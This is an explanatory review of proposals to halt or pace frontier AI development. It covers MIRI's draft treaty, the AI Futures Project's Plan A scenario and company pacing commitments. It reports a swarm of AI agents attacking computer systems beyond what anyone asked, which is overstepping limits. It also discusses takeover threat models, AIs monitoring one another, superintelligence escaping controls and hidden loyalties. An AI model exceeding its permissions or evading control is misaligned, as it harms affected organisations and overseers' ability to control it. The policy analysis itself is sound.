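MIRI thinks a national project would start an arms race and would still have to solve alignment in a hurry. It doesn't expect the Light-Touch scenario to last, because governments will step in once AI becomes important to their armed forces and economies. Until then, companies might release models that help terrorists make biological weapons, which seem much easier to build than to defend against. Threat of Sabotage would slow AI down, but only while countries could see each other's projects and damage them.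 They probably could as long as training needs many thousands of chips, but this is less certain once it needs fewer.

The off switch has the broadest appeal of any part of the plan. People who doubt that AI will escape control may still want governments to be able to stop it in a crisis, and building the switch doesn't commit anyone to using it. The low ratings for a halt are less persuasive because they assume that countries have managed to set it up and enforce it. MIRI lists "difficult to implement" as a separate drawback, and a failed attempt could leave the world in one of the other three scenarios. MIRI also concedes that a halt is not a complete strategy, because someone must still decide what comes after it.

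### The terms of the draft treaty

MIRI explains in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that members of Congress and others had asked it for concrete proposals. The full draft has fifteen articles and defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Such capability would be hard to prove in advance, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

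**Training (Articles II and IV).** The limits use FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations that a training run performs.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only approved methods |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
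| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

Some companies already train models with more compute than the upper limit would allow. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that before training, so it proposes limiting compute instead.

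**Chips (Articles V to VII).** Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. If they could not confirm what a facility's chips were doing, its owner would have to switch them off.

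The number 16 follows from the training limits. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. They would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years, so a banned run on undeclared chips would be very slow. But inspectors could not easily enforce a limit this low. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 to be fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

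**Research (Articles VIII and IX).** The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training spread across many sites. An international body would decide which projects to ban and which to monitor, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Medical AI and other narrow applications would remain legal. Each country would set up an agency to enforce the rules, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers.

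The restrictions on research are probably the most controversial part of the treaty, and Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They include them because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate it would be 243 times lower, and a project that takes two years on 16 chips today would take three days on the same chips. The restrictions are therefore partly meant to keep surveillance from spreading to home computers.

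**States that stay out, cheat or leave (Articles VI, XI, XII and XV).** Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. If a country or group seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members would usually begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could seize its chips, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and stop once the threat had ended. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The remaining members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

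These rules would work better against small states than against the United States and China. Those two would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so either could block a surprise inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. The other could still act alone on "credible evidence", and the draft asks countries not to retaliate against justified attacks, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to comply. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran and the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

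The draft also depends on assumptions about AI that date from 2025. It concentrates on training because models then did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do this, a treaty would also have to control their use, which requires more invasive monitoring. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of research at the leading companies, so a treaty signed now would probably need those controls.

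### Enforcement and freedom

Some critics fear that a body able to track chips, inspect data centres and question scientists could become oppressive. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the risk of tyranny is greater without a treaty. They argue that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research. They suggest shared control and narrow legal powers as safeguards.

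Their comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would last for decades. The American law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it may conflict with free speech, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question. The AI rules would also affect far more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, whom governments could plausibly track, but that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. A small group working on a different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers.

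### Lost benefits

Townhall's opinion piece *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) favours regulation and better security over a ban. People who share that view worry about what would be lost under a ban. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, end the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They try to limit the loss by letting people keep using existing models and by exempting such things as medical technology and self-driving cars. They would keep AI chips in use for the same reason. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would be safer, since a country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but it would end many harmless uses.

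Supporters of a temporary ban can also argue that it would only delay most of the benefits of superintelligence, while extinction would be permanent. Those benefits would still come too late for people who die during the ban from diseases that better AI might have cured, and how much the delay would improve safety is a separate dispute. Supporters of a permanent ban can't make this argument, because they would give up the benefits for good.

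### Who stops first

A ban could make matters worse if careful developers obeyed it and reckless ones carried on. MIRI agrees, which is why it wants a global treaty. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A deal between the two countries that they didn't enforce elsewhere might gain a couple of years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how the two countries could act together, starting with a joint pledge against some uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then warn each other about major training runs and test ways of checking compliance before either accepted binding limits. It is still uncertain whether those checks would catch a hidden project.

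The objection is stronger against supporters who want one country to ban superintelligence first. Miotti wants the United States to ban it at home while seeking an international agreement, and the Sanders bill would do much the same. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, the former British defence secretary Des Browne proposes that Britain ban it first and then build a coalition. More than 70 members of the British Parliament backed a ban in September 2026, but the government rejected it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Britain would give up little in any race by banning superintelligence, but it would also do little to slow the leading developers, which are mostly American and Chinese. An American ban could slow them, but would put the United States behind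 if China didn't follow.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, but they think a frightening accident or public pressure could change that quickly. At the UN in September 2026, world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement* (2026), Aguirre welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical solutions.

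### How a ban could end

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without building it. He thinks a ban would lead governments to set up an approved project to build it, according to the Marketing AI Institute. That would give the most powerful technology ever made to institutions that already have armies and police, which he calls "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

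MIRI's conditions for lifting the halt partly answer this. Engineers often use theory and smaller tests to judge a design before they build it, and the treaty would leave existing models available for such tests. But the case for a ban rests on the premise that developers can learn little about superintelligence from success with weaker systems. If so, several years of such success shouldn't reassure anyone, and the halt could end safely only if researchers understood AI well enough to predict how a far more capable system would behave. MIRI's conditions also include a globally monitored development project, which is close to what Ball fears, although it would come after a long period of research and public debate.

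The draft has no expiry date, and changing its main terms would require the agreement of every member of the Executive Council. This protects the halt from commercial pressure, but either the United States or China could keep it in place after the other thought it safe to resume development. Countries outside the council would have no vote. The halt could also end before anyone was ready. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

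## The case for a negotiated slowdown between the United States and China

The AI Futures Project shares MIRI's fear that a race to superintelligence could end in human extinction, but it would slow AI development rather than stop it. It wants the United States and China to agree on a slower pace and to publish nearly all their AI research, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. The group released the proposal in July 2026 as a 90-page scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and describes it as "the least bad plan we currently know of". Thomas Larsen led the work, and his five co-authors include Greenblatt, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group.

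The scenario recommends the deal, publishing research, limiting AI capabilities, and preparing a way to destroy chips if the deal fails. It also predicts how other countries, the economy and the technology would respond. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them. The scenario therefore assumes good American decisions but has to give China believable reasons to agree.

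Some readers still struggled to tell the two apart. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, made this complaint. For example, Alexander says that the AIs start building superintelligence in 2040 partly to keep the story moving, and that if they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that time.

### Why a race concentrates power

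Most arguments for slowing down concern loss of control. The AI Futures Project adds one that would hold even if alignment turned out to be easy. An aligned superintelligence does what somebody wants, and after a race that would be the head of the winning company, or a president who had taken charge of it. For some months, this tiny group would control the world's only superintelligences, running as a huge number of copies. The AIs would present options for what to do next, and some would amount to taking over the world, even if nobody had planned a coup.

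In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons. He argues that a president could not use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States because they are of little use in domestic politics, whereas superintelligence would be useful there and everywhere else. He also expects AI to take almost all jobs, which would give governments less reason to care what their citizens want.

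This argument can hold even if, as the group predicts, the winner of the race has only a small lead, because fast enough recursive self-improvement would make that lead decisive. In the group's timeline for an unrestrained race, set out in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), AI research runs 10,000 times as fast as today by early 2031. At that speed, a one-month lead equals more than 800 years of research at today's pace. If AI improves much more slowly, a month's lead would not be decisive, and several companies would probably share power. The argument therefore depends on the forecast of a very fast takeoff.

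As a remedy, Plan A would have many developers at about the same level, all working in public view. Other proposals call for a single national project, which might be easier to control but would put the result in fewer hands.

### The deal in 2029

In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 election. In 2029 a new president proposes that the two countries end the race, and China accepts. The Chinese government shares the American government's worries about job losses, unrest and rogue AI. It also fears what the United States might do with superintelligence, and because China is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position.

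The deal has to work even if each government expects the other to cheat. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what chips they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. All new training stops during this period so that neither side can rush ahead before the checks are in place, but people can keep using existing models. Most other countries then join the arrangement, known in the scenario as the Consortium.

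Each government continues to regulate its own companies while the others watch. Kokotajlo expects the work to resemble US-Soviet cooperation during the Second World War more than an ordinary treaty. 80,000 Hours quotes him describing hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact and planning together. He notes that the wartime allies managed this without fully trusting each other, even while the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project.

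### Publishing nearly all AI research

Research restarts in 2030 under a rule of total research transparency. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, describes how this would work. Ordinary data centres would only run approved models for customers, whose conversations could stay private. All training and experiments would take place in separate research data centres. Companies would still own these, but American and Chinese monitors would make sure the companies recorded everything they did there.

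Some of the records would stay secret, including a model's weights and parts of its training data. Anyone could ask to see the rest, such as the code, the experiments and the AI systems' written reasoning. Members of the public could also buy compute in the research centres and study the newest models on the same terms as company researchers.

To stop thieves from copying the weights, the centres would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. Alexander says smuggling out a model at that rate would take decades, but the time depends on the model's size. A thousand terabytes would take about 32 years, while one terabyte would take about 12 days. The limit would therefore protect a small model much less. Even so, a thief would have to outbid other users for the bandwidth and disguise the stolen data, because all outgoing data would become public.

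The main argument for so much openness is that governments would regulate badly without it. Officials would have to decide which systems are safe enough to train, and today the only experts with the latest information work for the companies that want approval. If companies had to publish their safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), rivals and academics could check them for mistakes. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* summarizes the appeal in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

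Publication would also weaken the race. Many researchers think that current models' reasoning in text people can read helps safety. But each company has a reason to investigate faster methods that would make the reasoning unreadable, in case a rival does so first. A company would gain much less from developing such a method if every company had to share its methods immediately. Because training records would be public, it would also be hard for a company or government to give an AI a hidden loyalty to itself.

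The supplement concedes that openness could discourage some safety work. A company might avoid testing its models for bad behaviour if it could not keep embarrassing results private. The leading companies and much of the American executive branch would probably oppose the rule.

### Many companies, one ceiling

Once companies publish their methods, dozens of others in many countries catch up with the frontier. From 2030 to 2035 the Consortium lets them all build more capable AI, under a ceiling that it raises at the same rate for everyone. This gives safety researchers time to study each level of capability before companies move to the next. The Consortium aims to reach AI as good as the best human experts in about five years.

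The Consortium wants most of the improvement in AI to come from more compute and as little as possible from better algorithms (methods of designing and training AI). An owner or an enemy can shut down a data centre, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has spread. Larger models trained with familiar methods may also be easier to understand than smaller ones trained with new methods.

Even with a slowdown of this kind, the authors predict that the American economy will grow by about 50% in 2032 alone, and that only 17% of Americans will have jobs by 2038. The government would pay every adult a dividend from the sale of permits for robots and compute, rising from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035, adjusted for inflation. People in other countries would receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, which the authors call "a concession to political reality". The dividend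 would replace lost wages and give Americans a reason to support the deal.

Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50% growth in a year. The authors say they are unsure of their economic figures. The inspections and capability limits could work with much less growth, but a smaller dividend would do less to keep voters' support.

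### Mutually assured compute destruction

A long slowdown creates its own danger because companies keep building data centres. By 2034 the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100 chips. If the deal collapsed in 2035, the race would restart with far more compute than in 2029 and go much faster. The proposal's goal is to keep progress reversible, so that a collapse would return the world roughly to where it was before the deal.

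The proposed solution borrows from nuclear deterrence. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's armed forces, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep running. If China caught the United States cheating, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres in Mongolia, and the United States would do the same to China's in Canada. A country that cheated would therefore lose most of its compute. The sites would be remote so that an attack would destroy machines without killing many people or starting a world war.

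### From expert-level AI to superintelligence

In 2035 AI matches or exceeds top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops increasing its capabilities. Regulators do not yet trust these systems, so they keep them in guarded data centres, where AIs from different companies and countries monitor one another. A superintelligence could probably escape such controls, so the Consortium pauses before anyone builds one.

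The AIs then spend about five years on alignment research, working in enormous numbers and much faster than people. By 2040, researchers are confident enough in the results to give AIs control of some of the most dangerous decisions. In Alexander's account, a president would still set policy, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear weapons and could refuse a launch order given without good reason. Humans could no longer change their minds and shut the AIs down. The AIs then begin to move carefully to superintelligence.

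The plan allows the pause to continue if nobody has solved alignment by 2040. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone, so the plan depends on help from AIs that are capable and honest enough to be useful.

### How the five plans compare

The scenario also briefly describes the other ways the United States might respond in 2029. Greenblatt labeled his plans with a similar set of letters in 2025, but with different meanings. His Plan D, for example, involved a small safety team inside an unhelpful company.

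- **Plan A** is the verified slowdown.
- **Plan B** is to sabotage Chinese AI projects and spend the extra lead on safety. In the scenario, the president merges the leading American projects into one, and the two countries move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage.
- **Plan C** is to "burn the lead". The leading American company slows down for as long as it can without letting China catch up. A variant called C+ adds regulation at home and measures such as export controls.
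- **Plan D** is to race at almost full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety.
- **Plan S** is to shut down progress at the frontier for at least a few years, and perhaps indefinitely.

Lifland compares them in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*. Hamamoto gives the figures:

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that the plan happens |
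|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with only cyberattacks | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Included in "other" |

The times and the chances of a good outcome are Lifland's median estimates. They assume the United States attempts the plan from early 2029, and cover both good and bad attempts. The last column gives the range across five of the authors, all of whom consider Plan D the most likely. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D.

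80,000 Hours reports a 5–20% chance that Plan A "or something like it" happens. In another interview, Lawfare asked Kokotajlo why he had already changed his estimate. Kokotajlo also put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15% and compared the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

Lifland's figures imply that Plan A improves both the odds of avoiding takeover and the odds of a great future if takeover is avoided. If a great future requires avoiding takeover, the chance of one in a world that avoids it is 40% under Plan D (10 divided by 25) and 58% under Plan A (42 divided by 72). Most of the difference between the plans comes from avoiding takeover, but a substantial part comes from what happens afterwards, as one would expect if the argument about power is right.

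Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 0.47 points. Moving it to Plan C instead raises the chance by 0.15 points. Campaigners for Plan C would therefore need to shift about three times as much probability as campaigners for Plan A to reduce the risk of takeover by the same amount. That may well be possible, because Plan C requires much less of governments.

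### What drives the differences

Time and effort account for much of the gap between Plans A and D. In Lifland's comparison, safety researchers have a total of 200 years of labour under Plan D and a million years under Plan A, where they also have 200,000 times as much compute. How much the extra labour and compute help depends on how hard alignment is. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D, while Greenblatt gives 55%. Estimates for Plan A range only from 70% to 81%. Plan A therefore raises the chance of avoiding takeover by at least 60 percentage points in Kokotajlo's view and by at most 26 in Greenblatt's.

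Plan B does better than Plan C in the table because sabotage buys time, but it carries a high risk of war, and a government could easily commit the sabotage and skip the slowdown. In the scenario, negotiations fail under Plans B, C and D because the United States will not let Chinese inspectors verify its compliance, a concession that Plan A requires American leaders to make.

The choice between Plans A and S depends mostly on how long a deal would last. The authors think Plan S might be better than their own plan. It is simpler, so regulators would be less likely to get it wrong. But they think even a well-run shutdown might collapse within about a decade, and alignment researchers would have learned less by then because they had no new systems to study.

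Nate Soares of MIRI disagrees. He calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but expects people who use AI to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. According to thezvi, he thinks Plan A's main value is that it might produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to Plan S. That would require them to stop just when AI was making their countries very rich.

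### Openness against security

Total research transparency would help secret projects as well as safety researchers. The authors guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to such projects under their proposal, compared with 47% if researchers worked behind a guarded boundary and released only edited reports, and 14% if researchers and auditors could not leave the site or send any information out.

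They accept the leaks because they think bad regulation is the greater danger, and because outsiders could not check anything under the most secure option. Keeping algorithms secret from a determined state is extremely difficult, so they would rather limit the discovery of new ones. Weights would remain secret, and a secret project would have far less compute than the public ones.

Critics reply that some published methods might improve models whose weights anyone can already download, perhaps enough to make them dangerous. They also doubt that publication would remove the incentive to race, because a company that used a new method first could still profit before others caught up. And governments could not take the information back if they changed their minds, although the rest of the plan tries to make progress reversible.

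The last objection is a good reason to begin with guarded research and edited reports, because governments could publish more later but couldn't take back what they had already published. However, scrutiny would be weaker in the first years, when regulators would have the least experience. Companies could also keep their methods, and perhaps their AIs' hidden loyalties, secret for longer.

### Whether AI would stay near human level

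Plan A would keep billions of expert-level AIs working for years without letting them become superintelligent, which may be unrealistic. With so many AIs doing research, even on alignment, some might discover a way to build superintelligence with little compute, and somebody might then use it well before 2040. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reader points out that an advanced AI in *AI 2027* needs only two months to work out how to build a more capable successor that shares its goals.

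One reply is that sudden improvements that work with much less compute than the leading projects use have been rare. The person replying would worry more given a reason to expect far more effort to find them under Plan A. Billions of AI researchers look like such a reason, so the historical record is weak evidence about this period. A better reply is that the Consortium would control what these AIs worked on and could see the results. That might prevent deliberate research into more powerful AI, but nobody knows how well regulators could separate it from alignment research.

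### Limiting compute instead of algorithms

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, argues that the plan could make a collapse of the deal much more dangerous. Under the plan, compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also start using every algorithm the Consortium had published but banned.

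The threat to destroy compute is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts it would work. Detection might take days, by which time the cheating country could have finished or copied its best models elsewhere. It might also have sent troops to defend its data centres.

The hardest problem is whether a country would carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centres if the other violated the agreement. The fear of retaliation that underlies nuclear deterrence would discourage China from destroying American data centres, since the United States would then destroy China's. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots so that the United States could not quickly rebuild, which would wreck most of both economies. Davidson suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That might make the threat credible, but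 letting AI launch attacks on its own seems to conflict with the aim of keeping it under human control.

His alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories at first and let capabilities grow slowly through better algorithms. A collapse of the slowdown would then be less explosive. Governments could also add compute later if this approach proved unsafe, but would find it very hard to scrap data centres that had become valuable. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak and that the resulting AIs may be harder to understand.

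Defenders of Plan A can reply that speed is only one source of risk. People should know more about alignment in 2035 than in 2029, so a faster race might still start from a safer position. Davidson also accepts that the extra speed matters little to someone who thinks today's race will almost certainly end in disaster. It matters most to people who put the present risk at about 10%, because in their view the plan could turn a slow, fairly safe transition into a fast and dangerous one.

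Davidson leans towards starting with limits on compute but is not sure. His option looks like the safer first step until someone shows that the threat of destruction would work. Plan S does not avoid the problem either, because the scenario's version lets chip factories keep expanding slowly. In *Plan A*, published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) asks others to write competing scenarios in similar detail, and one that limits compute would be a good candidate.

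### Whether the deal would last

The plan assumes that any agreement will weaken with time. Astral Codex Ten cites the START agreements, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make secret projects easier. The plan therefore moves as fast as its authors think is safe and aims to finish within a decade or two.

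Speed doesn't help if the two countries can't agree on the terms. Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most likely to attract China are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Under the plan, Chinese companies get American algorithms and time to catch up. According to Forethought, America's share of world compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. If the deal then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win the race. Davidson thinks this could lead to a global dictatorship, but that the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of dictatorship.

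Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor everyone's chips but not how they would decide what to allow. This is a serious gap, because the Consortium would have to make that decision every time it considered raising the ceiling. If China thought a new system was safe and the United States did not, good inspections would not resolve the disagreement.

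People who do not expect superintelligence soon have little reason to accept any of these drawbacks. In the discussion of *Our Response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic who works on AI policy, one participant traces almost every other disagreement to whether people expect superintelligence soon. For those who do, the plan may start too late. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the scenario's deal begins.

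Partly for that reason, the scenario's order of events may not be the best one to follow. In August 2026 the group wrote that the United States might do better to regulate its own companies first and seek an international deal afterwards. Kokotajlo now favours this order. He argues that Chinese companies depend heavily on American progress, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China too.

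## The case for slowing through company commitments and national law

Many people inside the leading AI companies also want to start pacing before the United States has a deal with China. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Companies would first make their own commitments, and national law would then bind every frontier developer.

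### The employees' statement

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

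This request is modest because, like MIRI's off switch, it concerns the means of slowing down and leaves open when to use them. That probably helped it attract so many signatures. The published version lists 1,171 employees, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google's head of AI safety and alignment, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

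### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed a way to begin slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September. Days earlier, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

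He did not support the calls for a pause in 2023. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are good enough to study, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He stresses that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

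His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
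3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei modeled the arrangement on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The later steps depend on this one, because a company has little reason to keep to a speed limit if it can't tell whether its competitors are doing the same.

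Competing companies that agree to limit what they produce may break competition law, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination will need government support. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain research if a model fails. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work. They would resume only after someone had analysed the problem and put precautions in place. The scheme is weaker if models can recognise tests, because it takes effect only when a model fails, whereas Amodei's limits would apply even if every model passed.

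For the international step, Amodei describes a series of agreements, each harder to reach than the last. Governments might first ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They might then agree to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and could become much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other, though inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can measure the speed of research. A full pause would be the most demanding agreement, and by November Amodei was calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

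Two rivals responded on the day the essay appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In a post that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*, he called giving evaluators employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would "do the same". Like Amodei, Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping. He also said that OpenAI could act on safety without waiting for a law or an exemption from competition rules.

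Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, wrote only "Dario is right". This endorsed the general idea, whereas Altman had made a promise that outsiders could check. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. He proposed five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

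The law would start by requiring companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it and again when they begin using it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. These rules would cover the situation in the AI Futures Project's test of liability law, where the most dangerous system was one the company had never released.

Under the second principle, government agencies or outside bodies they license would test frontier models. The government could block a model's training, release or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but only through a well-defined process. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports this power in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but he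 would still trust the government with those calls more than the companies.

The third principle would make embedded evaluators compulsory at every frontier company.

The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei says that companies have for years used AI in small ways to help develop new models, such as writing code to filter data, and that the danger comes when AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. To draw a line between the two, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially.

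Suppose a company finishes training such a model on 1 March. Its safety staff can start using the model immediately. The researchers trying to make the next model more capable have to keep using the old one until 30 April under a 60-day wait, or 30 May under a 90-day wait. Progress continues, but each improvement takes longer to help produce the next. The rule would need a careful definition of "significantly" more capable, or a company could avoid it by making many small improvements.

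The fifth principle would let the government set capability thresholds. In *AI*, a newsletter article on the essay, Parekh (2026) explains that a company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. This is the part of the plan closest to Carlsmith's idea of keeping the frontier inside the safety range. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. A regulator can count compute, but deciding whether safety has kept up requires the kind of judgement he expects to be disputed.

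Some members of the industry want federal rules to include preemption, which would stop states from passing their own AI laws. Amodei says federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with them. He would accept preemption on matters such as deepfakes and content labelling, but not on frontier AI.

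These terms would expose Anthropic to stricter state laws and to lawsuits, which is some evidence that Amodei is not simply asking for rules that suit his company. Anthropic's lobbying in the autumn was less ambitious. In October the press obtained a draft bill the company had shared with a few congressional offices. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

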